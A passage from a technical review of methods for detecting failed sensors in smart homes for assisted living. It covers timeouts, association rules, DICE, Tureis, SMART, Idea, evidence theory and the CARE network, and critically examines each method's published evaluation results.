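Across eight datasets, Kodeswaran and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of activities triggered only one sensor. But these activities can be among the most important to detect. Moore and colleagues give the example of a person with dementia whose carers rely on an alert when she leaves the house. If the front door sensor fails, the carers won't be alerted.

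Average accuracy can almost completely hide a recogniser's failure to detect one activity. The Ulster test data is half of the 245 activities, or about 122, and the 18 cases of leaving the house make up about 15% of it. A recogniser that missed all 18 and got everything else right would still score 85%. If accuracy stayed at 100% when each of the other 13 sensors was shut down, the average over all 14 shut-down tests would be about 99%.

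The loss is even less visible when the score is based on time. If a resident leaves twice a day and takes five seconds to walk through the door each time, missing every exit affects only about 0.01% of the day. *Maintenance Required* (2024) similarly criticises the usual measure of performance on CASAS data because the class "Other" occurs more often than activities of interest such as entering the home.

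Giving every activity equal weight helps, but a recogniser that loses one of seven activities can still average 86% recall. Reporting recall separately for each activity, with each sensor removed in turn, would make the loss obvious. With 14 sensors and seven activities, the table would have 98 numbers, including a zero in the row for the front door sensor.

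## Detecting a failed sensor from the behaviour of the others

The simplest way to find a dead sensor is to wait until it has been silent for too long. This is quick for a thermometer that reports every minute but slow for a contact sensor on a cupboard door. Most detectors therefore check whether a sensor's events fit those of other devices in the home.

### Timeouts

A timeout rule raises an alarm when the time since a sensor's last message exceeds a limit. Hnat and colleagues chose short limits for sensors that report regularly, such as two seconds for a water meter and five minutes for a weather sensor. For motion and contact sensors, they chose 36 hours.

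Reporting a sensor as failed after too short a silence causes false alarms. Suppose a resident opens the grocery cupboard once a day on average, at random times. The chance that a working contact sensor on its door stays silent for T days is exp(−T), which is 22% for 36 hours. To bring that chance below 1%, the system must wait about 4.6 days. By the same formula, a hall detector that fires 100 times a day would need only about 66 minutes, but people sleep and go out, so a practical limit has to be longer than a night.

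A timeout that flags silent sensors can raise false alarms when the residents go away for a weekend, because every event-driven sensor in the home goes quiet. It also misses any sensor that keeps sending false events. A regular "still alive" message would reveal a dead battery sooner, but a motion detector blocked by a coat would keep sending it.

### Motion sensors and appliances

*FailureSense* (Munir and Stankovic, 2014) uses the switching of electrical appliances as evidence of where somebody is. A person who switches on a kitchen lamp by hand usually passes the kitchen motion detector shortly before or afterwards. If the lamp keeps coming on without the detector reporting motion, the detector has probably failed.

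According to ElHady and Provost, the software takes each moment when an appliance goes on or off and measures the time to the nearest motion event before it and after it, within five minutes. It does this for each pair of sensor and appliance, then describes the usual intervals t with a Gaussian mixture:

p(t) = w₁N(t; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w_K N(t; μ_K, σ_K²)

Each N is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the weights w add up to 1. Several curves are useful because one lamp can have several typical intervals. The detector might fire 3 seconds before the lamp comes on if the resident has just walked in, and 40 seconds before if she has been sitting at the table. The software raises an alarm when new intervals differ from the learned pattern by more than a threshold, which it sets separately for each pair. A dead or blocked detector produces no intervals, and one moved to the bedroom fires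 at the wrong times.

Munir and Stankovic trained the system on about two thirds of the data from three homes and tested it on the rest. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that caused an alert.

| Failure | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Obstructed view | 90.5% | 84.4% |
| Moved location | 86.8% | 89.0% |

When several motion sensors were dead at the same time, FailureSense still found 86.6% of them on average, probably because it compares each sensor with appliances rather than with the other motion sensors.

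The method's main weakness is slow detection, with a median delay that averaged 22.08 hours, which ElHady and Provost consider unsuitable for emergencies. It also works poorly for sensors that have no appliance nearby, and it relies on people switching appliances on by hand. If a timer or phone app turned on a lamp in an empty kitchen, a working detector there would look as if it had failed.

### Missing events and false events

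Software can also compare two sensors with each other. In *Using temporal correlation and time series to detect missing activity-driven sensor events*, Ye, Stevenson and Dobson (2015) looked for pairs of sensors that usually fire within a set time of each other. If one fires without the other, the software reports a missing event. They also tried predicting each sensor's next event from its own history, but this worked less well, and combining the two methods barely helped.

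They tested the method by deleting random events from the first Kasteren home. The approximate results below come from ElHady and Provost's survey.

| Share of data used for training | Precision | Recall, 10% of events deleted | Recall, 90% of events deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 78% | 85% | 75% |

Recall falls because the deletions also remove the events that would have exposed the gap. When 90% of events are deleted at random, a particular partner event has a 10% chance of remaining. If a sensor has five partners, there is a 41% chance that at least one of their events remains. The second row looks much better, but it leaves less than three days of data for testing. Ye and his co-authors said that the dataset was too small and too short for a proper evaluation.

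Finding false events requires a different check. Ye, Stevenson and Dobson (2016), in *Detecting Abnormal Events on Binary Sensors in Smart Home Environments*, introduced CLEAN, which looks for events that do not belong with the others in the same minute. It needs no training data, only a description of where each sensor is, what object it is on and who uses that room or object. The descriptions form hierarchies, in which "bedroom", for example, comes under "sleeping area". The similarity of two entries in a hierarchy is

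2N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + 2N₃)

where N₃ is the number of steps from the top of the hierarchy to their nearest common ancestor, and N₁ and N₂ are the steps from that ancestor down to each entry. The distance between two sensor events is 1 minus the average of their similarities in location, object and user.

Suppose the fridge and stove sensors are both in the kitchen and have the same user. In the object hierarchy, "fridge" and "stove" are one step below "appliance", which is one step below the top, so their object similarity is 2/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.5. The distance between the two events is 1 minus the average of their location, object and user similarities, which is 1 − (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.17. A toilet flush sensor with the same user but nothing else in common with the fridge is at a distance of 1 − (0 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. CLEAN groups events that are within 0.5 of each other, so the fridge and stove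 events form a cluster and the flush stays outside it.

CLEAN sorts the clusters by size and finds the biggest drop from one to the next. If six clusters contain 40%, 38%, 12%, 5%, 3% and 2% of the events, the biggest drop comes after the second, so the first two count as normal activity. CLEAN then scores each event by multiplying the size of its cluster by its similarity to the nearest large cluster. The score is lower if the same sensor has produced abnormal events often or recently. CLEAN then finds the biggest drop in these scores and flags the events below it.

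In tests on four datasets, Ye and colleagues added random false events equal to between 10% and 90% of the original number. Most of the events CLEAN flagged were false, but it missed many other false events. In the second Kasteren home, recall was about 25% with few false events and about 60% with many. CLEAN did better when the front door contact in the first Kasteren home fired every minute, with a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 80%. Faults are harder to detect in a sensor that normally fires often.

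Removing the flagged events also improved the recogniser's accuracy. In the first Kasteren home, it brought accuracy close to the level on the original data, but the gain in the second home was small. Random forests were the most accurate overall on the noisy data, which supports the expectation that they would handle noise better than a single decision tree.

CLEAN can't detect missing events, and it needs other sensors to be active for comparison. On the last day of recording in the second Kasteren home, a kitchen motion sensor kept firing while the resident was out. CLEAN raised no alarm because no other sensor fired. This fault was already in the public dataset, not injected by the researchers.

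A second resident also causes problems for CLEAN. One segment from a two-person home contained three real events from a bedroom and two from a bathroom. The researchers added nine false events, four of them from one sensor. Those four formed the largest cluster, and CLEAN flagged the two real bathroom events as noise.

### Association rules

Shops use association rule mining to find products that customers often buy together. ElHady, Jonas and colleagues (2020), in *Sensor Failure Detection in Ambient Assisted Living Using Association Rule Mining*, used it to find sensors that are often active together. They worked with 31 motion sensors and three door contacts in the Aruba home, and used half of the data to learn the rules.

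The software moves a 30-second window through the data and lists the sensors that are on in each window. It then looks for rules of the form "if X is active, so is Y", using two measures:

support(X → Y) = windows containing X and Y / all windows

confidence(X → Y) = windows containing X and Y / windows containing X

Suppose there are 10,000 windows. The fridge contact is active in 400, the stove motion detector in 600 and both in 320. The rule "fridge → stove" has a support of 320/10,000, or 3.2%, and a confidence of 320/400, or 80%.

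Ordinary support puts sensors in rarely used rooms at a disadvantage, so the researchers used relative support, which is the number of shared windows divided by the number for the least active sensor in the rule. Here it is 320/400, or 80%. They required a relative support of at least 15% and a confidence of at least 60%, so "fridge → stove" passes. The reverse rule, "stove → fridge", fails because its confidence is only 320/600, or 53%. The fridge contact can therefore help to reveal a dead stove detector, but not vice versa.

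For each sensor on the right-hand side of a rule, the software keeps the rule with the highest confidence, the one with the highest support and the two with the best balance of both. Every sensor starts with a health score of 1. When a rule's conditions are met but one expected sensor does not trigger, the software updates the scores of the sensors in that rule. It reports a failure when a score falls below about 0.36.

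One miss is weak evidence that a sensor has failed, since a rule with 80% confidence is wrong 20% of the time even when both sensors work. If misses were independent, three in a row would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time.

The researchers injected three kinds of failure, one sensor at a time. Detection means noticing that a sensor has failed, and isolation means identifying which one.

| Failure | Detection precision | Detection recall | Isolation precision | Isolation recall |
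|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | 94.9% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 91.2% |
| Obstructed view for five days | 85.6% | 80.9% | 99.5% | 82.9% |
| Moved location | 95.8% | 74.0% | 98.6% | 68.4% |

These scores are based on time windows, whereas the FailureSense scores are based on alerts and failures, so the two tables can't be compared directly. The moved-location row covers only 13 moves. Moves were hardest to detect when activity at the old and new locations was closely related.

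The averages also leave out six of the 34 sensors. The method couldn't check these six because they never appeared on the right-hand side of a rule. They included two of the test's three door contacts, which is a serious gap for any system meant to notice when somebody leaves home.

Isolating a fail-stop failure took 2 to 7 hours for 13 sensors, 12 to 24 hours for six, 24 to 48 hours for five and at least 120 hours for the other four. Sensors in busy areas were quicker to isolate. These figures leave out part of the delay because each simulated failure began when the sensor would next have fired. If a cupboard contact sensor fails on Monday and nobody opens the cupboard until Thursday, the figures exclude those three days.

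Precision would also be lower in ordinary use, because the tests contained about as much faulty data as clean data. On the data ElHady and colleagues used to choose their settings, the method flagged 87.7% of faulty windows and 1.6% of clean ones. With equal amounts of both, about 98% of flagged windows would be faulty, but if only one window in 100 were faulty, about 36% would be. A carer would see fewer separate false alarms than this suggests, since neighbouring windows overlap. The four weeks of data used to choose the settings also came from the test period, which may have made the results slightly too favourable.

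### Groups of sensors and their order

DICE, which Choi and colleagues introduced in 2018, also uses the order of events. It learns from fault-free data which groups of sensors are active together and how likely each group is to follow another. According to ElHady and colleagues, DICE then raises an alarm while the home is in use if a sensor is missing from a known group, or if a group follows one that it never followed in the training data.

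Suppose the fridge and stove sensors always fire together, followed by the hall detector and then the bedroom detector. If the stove detector stops working, the fridge contact fires alone and fails the group check. If the hall detector stops working, the kitchen group is followed directly by the bedroom detector, which is an unfamiliar transition between two familiar groups. After an alarm, DICE repeats its checks to narrow down which sensors may have failed.

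DICE needs no labels and little computing power, and it handles both binary and numeric sensors. But ElHady and colleagues object that it accepts any group that appears even once in the training data. One coincidence, such as a draught closing a door while somebody cooks, could therefore be treated as normal. The transition check has the opposite problem, because a harmless sequence that never occurred during training triggers an alarm. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of sensors, reaching 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, for 34 binary sensors, although a real home produces only a tiny fraction of them.

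### Several faults at once

DICE and the association rules both assume that only one sensor fails at a time. Seoul National University's *Design of Transient Sensor Anomaly Detection Machine Learning Algorithm* tests what happens when more than one fails at once. In its example, afternoon sunlight disturbs three motion sensors in Aruba's living room, and each misses about half of its activations.

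The proposed hypersphere method trains a separate neural network for each sensor. Each network takes as input the start time and length of a segment, plus the number and total duration of every sensor's activations, which is 70 numbers for 34 sensors. It maps these numbers to a point and learns to place normal segments near the origin and faulty ones far away. The detector raises an alarm when a point falls outside a hypersphere of a set radius around the origin. Training requires a small number of faulty examples. In the first version, a fault in one sensor also set off alarms for healthy ones, so the researchers changed the normal examples used to train each network.

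The comparison used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a faulty segment gets a higher fault score than a normal one; guessing gives 0.5. With one or two dead sensors, association rules scored 0.960 to 0.980 and the hypersphere method 0.878 to 0.944. With three faulty sensors, association rules fell to 0.438 to 0.812, while the hypersphere method reached 0.916. Association rules are the better choice when few sensors fail, but they can become no better than guessing when related sensors fail together.

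The hypersphere method is still far from reliable. When only one sensor missed events intermittently, its F1 was between 38.7% and 48.0% for two of the three living-room sensors. The test also favoured it, because the researchers trained and tested it on the same kind of injected faults. The comparison covered three sensors in one home.

Tureis, the 2026 detector from Borhani and colleagues, needs no faulty examples. It works as follows:

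1. For each minute, the software records whether each binary sensor was inactive or had a low, medium or high number of activations compared with its usual level. Numeric sensors also get two values that describe sudden changes.
2. It joins five minutes into a window. The researchers chose this length because it best separated related sensors from unrelated ones.
3. During training, it hides all the data from some sensors, and a small Transformer learns to reconstruct them from the rest.
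4. In use, it measures how badly the Transformer reconstructs each sensor and smooths this error over time. It reports a fault when the smoothed error exceeds the largest error seen for that sensor in 100 hours of clean data.
5. It then hides the faulty sensor's data, so that they no longer distort the reconstruction of the others, and continues looking for more faults.

Across five homes with one to nine residents, its average F1 for naming a single faulty sensor was 25.0% higher than that of DICE and 7.6% higher than that of ThingsDND, an earlier neural detector with the same lead author. With up to five faults at once, the differences grew to 35.4% and 17.6%. In these tests, the researchers told both rival methods how many sensors were faulty, which should have helped them. However, DICE was designed for single-resident homes, and four of the five homes had several residents or, in one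 case, 79 numeric sensors, so the comparison is weaker evidence for a simple home with one person and a few contact sensors.

Tureis found every case of drift and high noise in numeric sensors. It was less reliable at detecting sensors that had died or become stuck, because constant readings can look normal. A sensor whose activity varies a lot in clean data also gets a high alarm threshold, which makes its faults easier to miss.

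The researchers report that Tureis identifies faulty sensors within minutes, compared with hours or days for the older methods. Much of this difference may come from the tests. The Tureis test segments lasted only six hours, so a fault that would have taken a day to find counted as a miss rather than a long delay. ElHady and colleagues used two-week segments, which were long enough to record such delays. Tureis was about ten times faster than DICE and ThingsDND on the same segments, so it is probably faster in practice.

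### Stable routines and working neighbours

All detectors that compare devices need some of them to keep working, but most downtime in the four American homes came from failures that could silence many sensors at once. If the hub fails, the rule "fridge → stove" never applies, and the data look the same as those from an empty home. A home therefore also needs a timeout, which is better at finding this kind of failure because several sensors that normally report every few minutes all stop together.

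A neighbouring sensor that keeps sending false events causes a different error. If the fridge contact bounces whenever a lorry passes, each false event leads the software to predict motion near the stove. The stove detector correctly reports none, but its health score may fall.

Most of the detectors also assume that residents keep their routines. Suppose a resident starts eating cold breakfasts in summer, and the confidence of "fridge → stove" drops from 80% to 30%. The chance of three misses in a row rises from 0.8% to 34%, although both sensors work. CLEAN is less vulnerable to this because it relies on sensor positions, not past behaviour. But if somebody moves a sensor, its description is wrong until somebody updates it.

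The experiments provide little evidence of how well the detectors work when routines change. Borhani and colleagues tested their model on the week or so after its training data, which left little time for habits to change. Researchers at Seoul National University chose their test data at random from the whole recording, so their detector had already been trained on data from the same period.

The association-rule test covered about 12 weeks, and the contact on Aruba's kitchen back door did not fire during the first four. The rules for two motion sensors required that contact to fire first, so the software could not check either sensor during those weeks. The resident may have stopped using the back door, or the contact may have stopped working.

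## Recognising activities when sensors are missing

A failed sensor may stay in place for days or weeks before somebody replaces it, and the recogniser has to label activities in the meantime. Naive Bayes multiplies one probability for each sensor, so if the system knows which sensor has failed, it can simply leave out that sensor's factor. In the earlier example, the other evidence favoured cooking over drinking by 5 to 1, but the label changed to drinking because the dead fridge sensor didn't fire. Without the fridge factor, the odds stay at 5 to 1 and the label is cooking, with a probability of 83%.

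Decision trees and neural networks learn to use their inputs together, so they have no such factor to remove. Often, the system also hasn't detected the failure yet.

### One classifier for each missing sensor

SMART, which Krasimira Kapitanova and colleagues introduced in 2012, trains several classifiers to recognise the same activities from different subsets of the sensors. One classifier uses every sensor, and each of the others leaves out a different one. A home with 14 sensors needs 15 classifiers running at the same time.

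Suppose the fridge contact sensor has failed and the resident cooks. Fourteen of the fifteen classifiers use that sensor and treat the lack of a signal as evidence that the fridge wasn't opened, so they are more likely to label the activity as drinking. The fifteenth doesn't use the sensor and still labels the activity as cooking. A single disagreement is weak evidence of a failure, because the classifiers sometimes disagree even when every sensor works. According to Kodeswaran and colleagues, SMART identifies the failed sensor from the pattern of changes in the classifiers' accuracy relative to one another. The system could then take its labels from the classifier that doesn't use that sensor.

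This approach can find sensors that still report but report the wrong thing, such as a motion detector on a moved bookshelf. It also ignores failures that make no difference to the labels. Kapitanova's doctoral dissertation, *Robust Real-Time Event Services in Wireless Sensor Networks*, explains that some failures badly degrade an application while others may not affect it at all. A repair service can save visits by responding only to the failures that badly degrade the application.

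Kodeswaran and colleagues, who built a rival system, object that SMART can't detect the failure of a sensor that residents rarely use in any activity. They also say that the extra classifiers only help find failures and don't improve recognition accuracy.

SMART's tests covered only three meal activities, with one faulty sensor at a time. Meals are a favourable case because they usually involve several sensors. In the first Kasteren home, a classifier trained without the front door contact would have no way to recognise an exit.

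The number of classifiers to train also rises quickly if more than one sensor can fail. Covering every pair among 14 sensors takes another 91 classifiers, and covering every group of three takes 364 more. With the 71 sensors that Zhao and colleagues count in Kyoto7, covering the pairs alone takes 2,485.

### Many rules for each activity

Idea, the 2016 system from Kodeswaran and colleagues, uses a single recogniser that contains many overlapping rules. It learns them by association rule mining, the same technique that finds sensors that are often active together, but here each rule leads from a set of sensors to an activity. In the first Kasteren home, the rules for preparing breakfast include:

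- fridge, groceries cupboard and plates cupboard → breakfast
- groceries cupboard and plates cupboard → breakfast
- fridge and groceries cupboard → breakfast
- groceries cupboard → breakfast

A rule applies if all its sensors fired during the activity, in any order. If the fridge contact sensor fails, the first and third rules stop applying, but the second and fourth still indicate breakfast.

To choose a label, Idea adds up the confidences of the matching rules for each activity and multiplies the sum by how common the activity is. It also calculates two scores from the time of day and the duration. A rule matches on time if the activity falls within 1.5 standard deviations of the rule's usual value. The two scores help separate activities that use the same sensors. In this home, breakfast peaks at 11 am and dinner at 8 pm. Brushing teeth and sleeping both involve the toilet door at around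 10 pm, but brushing teeth takes about a minute and sleeping about six hours.

The researchers found that time distinguished activities better than sensors did, so they gave the time scores 1,000 times as much weight. A matching time rule with a confidence of 0.7 adds 700 points to an activity's total, whereas 18 matching sensor rules with perfect confidence could add at most 18. The sensors therefore matter mainly when several activities fit the time about equally well.

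This weighting makes Idea's main result harder to interpret. Across eight datasets, ElHady and Provost put its average loss of accuracy at about 0.5% with one failed sensor, 1% with three and 3% with seven. Naive Bayes and a hidden Markov model lost more in the same tests. Kodeswaran and colleagues attribute Idea's small losses to redundancy among the sensors, but a recogniser that relies mostly on the time of day will also lose little accuracy when sensors fail. They describe the other two models as learning from sensor events, so part of Idea's advantage may come from its use of time. Activities at unusual hours, such as cooking breakfast at 8 pm, would test that reliance better than sensor failures do.

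The averages also combine very different homes. Seven failures disable half of the sensors in the first Kasteren home but only 7% in the three CASAS recordings with 100 sensors. About 21% of the sensors in Aruba contribute nothing to Idea's recognition, so some simulated failures there could not have affected it. The researchers say they tested all possible combinations of failed sensors, but seven sensors out of 100 can fail in about 16 billion combinations, so they presumably tested only a sample for the larger homes.

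### Estimating the harm from a failure

Idea estimates how much each sensor matters before anything fails. For one activity and one sensor s, the estimate is

impact = Σ share(P) × [accuracy(P) − accuracy(P without s)] / accuracy(P)

where each P is a set of sensors that fired together during the activity in the training data, and the sum covers the sets that contain s. Idea counts a set's accuracy as 1 if no other activity could be confused with it. If another activity matches the same sensors and overlaps in time, the accuracy is 0.

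Suppose half of all breakfasts trigger the fridge, groceries and plates sensors, 30% trigger only groceries and plates, and 20% trigger only fridge and plates. If the groceries sensor fails, the first group triggers the same sensors as the third and can still be recognised as breakfast. The second group triggers only the plates sensor, which a snack at the same hour could also trigger. Idea therefore predicts that those breakfasts will be missed and puts the impact of the failure at 30%.

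Setting the accuracy to 0 whenever activities overlap is deliberately pessimistic, so that repairs come too early rather than too late. When the researchers compared the estimates with the actual results after removing a sensor's data, the error was zero in over 95% of cases. Many of those cases were easy because the sensor was unrelated to the activity, as a toilet flush sensor is to breakfast. The worst errors for breakfast in the first Kasteren home were 25%, for the groceries and plates sensors, and both were overestimates caused by other activities that also use the fridge.

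The estimates are used to decide when somebody should visit the home to repair sensors. In a simulation of 1,000 homes like the first Kasteren home, repairing every failure promptly required a visit every 47 days on average. When repairs were based on the estimated effect on recognition, the average gap between visits was 101 days for naive Bayes, 117 for the hidden Markov model and 207 for Idea. Fewer visits save money, but each unrepaired sensor leaves the home with less protection against the next failure and one fewer device to check a false event against. The simulated sensors failed independently, so the results don't account for a hub failure that stops them all from reporting.

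Kodeswaran and colleagues state that the benefit of fitting duplicate sensors grows only with the logarithm of the number of sensors. For example, if each sensor fails at a constant rate and lasts one year on average, the average time until two sensors have both failed is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 years. With four, it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.1 years, so four sensors last only about twice as long as one. The number of sockets in a home also limits how many duplicates can be fitted.

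### The rarity score

Idea also uses its recognised activities to find dead sensors. For each sensor, it lists the activities detected since the last event and calculates how likely a working sensor would be to stay silent through all of them:

ρ = P(silent | activity 1) × P(silent | activity 2) × … × P(silent | activity n)

The system raises an alarm when ρ, called the rarity score, falls below a threshold. If the resident has a drink and then cooks, and the fridge contact reports neither, the score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. With a threshold of 0.1, this score raises an alarm.

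The recogniser may have mislabelled those activities, so the researchers multiply each probability by the recogniser's accuracy, which is 0.93 for drinking and 0.89 for cooking. The score becomes (0.4 × 0.93) × (0.05 × 0.89), or about 0.017. This lowers the score and makes an alarm more likely, although the researchers say it adds some slack before an alarm.

Allowing for mislabelling should raise the score, because the fridge's silence is less surprising if the resident may not have been cooking. If a is the share of cooking labels that are correct, the probability of silence is

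a × 0.05 + (1 − a) × u

where u is the chance of silence during whatever activity really took place. Since u can't exceed 1, the probability is at most 0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11, or 0.154, for cooking. For drinking it is at most 0.93 × 0.4 + 0.07, or 0.442. The corrected score is therefore at most about 0.07. With a threshold of 0.05, the published formula would raise an alarm after these two activities, but the corrected one might not.

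The method also depends on recognising activities correctly without the sensor it is checking. If the dead fridge contact makes the recogniser label cooking as drinking, each silent episode multiplies the score by 0.4 instead of 0.05. Before the accuracy adjustment, the score falls below 0.01 after two cooking episodes if both are labelled correctly, but only after six if all are labelled as drinking.

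The score falls faster when an activity occurs often and reliably triggers the sensor. In the second Kasteren home, the system could detect a dead fridge contact sensor in about 12 hours by monitoring only eating, or 13 hours by monitoring only cooking. Monitoring only drinking took about 17 hours, even though drinking happened far more often, because fewer than half of the drinks involved the fridge. Monitoring the best combination of three activities roughly halved the detection time across the datasets.

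Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.001 reduced false alarms by a factor of 23 but made the median detection time 17 times longer. For a sensor that takes part in only 5% of activities, the score falls below 0.01 only after 90 activities in which the sensor stays silent. That would take eight days in the first Kasteren home, at about 11 activities a day. Idea can therefore find failures of seldom-used sensors, as its developers claim, but it does so slowly.

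A grave sensor needs a different check because the activity can't be detected without it. For the front door contact, Idea raises an alarm when it hasn't detected anybody leaving the house for longer than usual. Like other timeouts, this check can't easily distinguish a failed contact from a resident who has stayed in with a cold.

### Evidence theory

SMART either includes a sensor or leaves it out. Evidence theory, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, lets a recogniser partly trust a sensor. Each sensor divides a total support of 1 among the possible activities, and it can assign some of that support to "either", meaning that its reading doesn't distinguish between them.

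Suppose the stove detector fires and gives 0.6 to cooking and 0.4 to "either". The fridge contact is silent and gives 0.8 to drinking and 0.2 to "either". Dempster's rule combines them by multiplying every part of one sensor's support by every part of the other's:

- Cooking and "either" give 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to cooking.
- "Either" and drinking give 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to drinking.
- "Either" and "either" leave 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 undecided.
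- Cooking and drinking contradict each other, so the rule discards their product of 0.48.

Dividing the remaining values by their sum, 0.52, makes them add up to 1 again. Drinking wins with 0.62.

Now suppose a failure detector rates the fridge contact as only 25% reliable. Discounting multiplies the contact's support for drinking by 0.25, which leaves 0.2, and moves the rest to "either". The same calculation then favours cooking.

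| Treatment of the fridge contact | Cooking | Drinking | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trusted | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 25% reliable | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Ignored | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The last column is useful in care because a system can ask for confirmation when a large share of the support is undecided. But the theory does not supply the reliability figure. If a fault detector takes a day to identify a dead contact sensor, the recogniser will treat its readings as fully reliable for that day.

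Dempster's rule also assumes that the sensors provide independent evidence. If one failing hub silences two contact sensors and each silence gives 0.8 support to drinking, the rule combines them into 0.96 support, even though both silences have the same cause.

Ordinary probability can also represent partial trust. If the fridge contact has a 75% chance of being dead, the probability of silence is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.76 during cooking and 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85 during drinking. These values are so close that silence hardly affects the label. Most of the protection in the example therefore comes from including the sensor's reliability in the calculation, which naive Bayes can also do.

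Belief rules combine evidence theory with rules learned from examples. An ordinary rule outputs one activity, whereas a belief rule might assign a belief of 0.8 to cooking, 0.1 to drinking and 0.1 to "unknown" when fridge and stove events occur together. In an extended belief-rule system, each training example becomes a rule. A new set of readings activates each rule according to how closely they match, and the system combines the activated rules' conclusions. If the fridge's contact sensor fails while someone is cooking, the cooking rules match less closely but may still match better than the others.

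One version for binary sensors was tested with all 14 sensors in a home and with selected sets of 10 and 7. Its developers say it stays accurate even when an essential sensor fails, but this is possible only if another sensor also responds to the activity.

Using fewer sensors makes a failure less likely. Assuming the one-year mean sensor life used earlier, the chance of at least one failure in a month falls from 69% with 14 sensors to 57% with 10 and 44% with 7. But choosing sensors to avoid duplication removes the backups, so each failure is likely to do more harm.

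### Training with missing sensors

Training can also prepare a recogniser for sensor failures. Random sensor masking hides randomly chosen sensors in each training example but keeps the correct label. A recogniser that sometimes has to identify cooking without the fridge's contact sensor will also learn to use the stove and cupboard sensors.

Masking weakens the evidence that a naive Bayes classifier draws from a silent sensor. If the software hides the fridge contact in 10% of training examples, the classifier learns that the contact is silent in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5% of cooking episodes and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 46% of drinking episodes. Silence now favours drinking by 3.2 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. If the contact is silent and the other evidence favours cooking by 5 to 1, the classifier still labels the activity as cooking, with a probability of 61%. A fridge event carries the same weight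 as before, because masking reduces its probability by the same proportion in both activities.

Masking has a drawback when every sensor works, because the model gives less weight to a real silence. Its usefulness also depends on which sensors the software hides together. If the software hides each sensor independently 10% of the time, four kitchen sensors disappear together in only one training example in 10,000. The model would then be trained on almost no examples that resemble a failed hub or receiver, which can silence all four at once.

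Stochastic sensitivity addresses small errors in the readings without hiding whole sensors. It is the average squared change in a model's output when random disturbances change the inputs:

S = average of [f(x + Δx) − f(x)]²

Here x is the original input, Δx is the disturbance and f is the model. Training minimises both S and the ordinary classification error, so it favours models whose outputs stay steady when the input is disturbed.

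If a model adds up weighted readings from two sensors that normally agree, it produces the same score on clean data whether it gives one sensor a weight of 1 and ignores the other or gives each a weight of 0.5. If the disturbances are independent and have variance σ², the first choice of weights has a sensitivity of σ² and the second σ² × (0.5² + 0.5²), or half as much, so training spreads the weight across both sensors. If the same fault disturbs both readings equally, both choices have a sensitivity of σ², and spreading the weight gives no protection. A method that considers only small disturbances may also prepare a model poorly for losing every event from a sensor.

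### CARE's two views of an activity

CARE, the 2025 network from Zhao and colleagues, represents each activity as both a sequence and images. A bidirectional LSTM processes the events in order, and an image network processes two pictures. The first plots event order against sensors. The second is based on the floor plan, with a point for each sensor and a line for each step from one sensor to the next. Points and lines that occur more often are darker, so a stray event leaves only a faint mark.

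Each network produces a vector of 32 numbers. During training, CARE minimises

L = β × L_alignment + (1 − β) × L_classification

where β sets the balance between the two goals. The alignment loss moves the sequence and image vectors of the same kind of activity closer together and pushes those of different activities apart. For a pair that should match, the loss is

−log[exp(s/0.05) / Σ exp(sⱼ/0.05)]

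where s is the cosine similarity of the pair and the sum covers all the other vectors in the batch. Dividing by 0.05 makes small differences count. A lead of 0.1 in similarity becomes a factor of e², or about 7.4.

One view is meant to compensate when the other is damaged. For example, a false event in the middle of a sequence may distort the LSTM's output but hardly change the floor-plan picture. But both views come from the same log. If the fridge's contact sensor fails, the fridge disappears from the sequence and both pictures, and alignment cannot restore it. The alignment loss also adds little on clean data. A version of CARE that combined the two views without it performed about as well, and the largest reported gain from alignment was 1.3% in F1 on Kyoto7.

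### What the corruption test measures

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE's resistance to faults by training it on clean data and testing it on altered data. They chose 5% or 10% of the test activities and replaced 5% or 10% of the events in each chosen activity with default values, such as OFF for a motion detector or CLOSE for a door. The table gives the accuracy of the version with a bidirectional LSTM. The last column comes from a separate test on clean data, in which they trained the model on the earliest 70% of the recording and tested it on the rest.

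| Home | Clean | 5% of activities, 5% of events | 5% of activities, 10% of events | 10% of activities, 5% of events | Clean, tested on later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 89.5% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Cairo | 88.9% | 86.6% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 73.2% |
| Kyoto7 | 73.3% | 73.7% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 68.1% |

The researchers conclude that CARE is highly resilient, but the faults in this test are very small. Altering 5% of the events in 5% of the activities affects about one event in 400. If half of those events already had the value OFF or CLOSE, the replacement would change only about one event in 800. If the 35 sensors in Milan were equally busy, a dead sensor would remove about 3% of all events, more than 20 times as many.

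The test also limits how much accuracy can fall. If the faults affect 5% of the activities, even a recogniser that mislabels all of them loses at most 5 percentage points. A failed contact sensor on the bathroom door would affect every visit to the bathroom.

A dead detector sends no event, but an event changed from ON to OFF stays in CARE's sequence with its sensor, approximate time and new state. The LSTM's input therefore still shows that the stove detector sent an event at breakfast. The change is closer to a real loss in the floor-plan picture, which leaves out OFF events.

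Accuracy barely changes as the number of faults rises, and on Kyoto7 it is slightly higher with faults than without. With faults, the standard deviations between runs were 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points, as large as most of the differences in the table. Cairo's test set contains about 253 activities, so the drop from 88.9% to 86.6% is about six activities. Some of these differences may be variation between training runs.

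Zhao and colleagues also tested DeepCASAS and TDOST with the smallest amount of corruption. On Kyoto7, DeepCASAS's F1 fell by 1.1% to 59.2%, while TDOST's rose by 0.5% to 70.5%. CARE's fell by 0.2 points to 73.1%, which was still the highest of the three. Because TDOST's score rose, these results don't support the researchers' statement that CARE degrades less than both of the others, though TDOST's improvement on worse data is probably due to chance.

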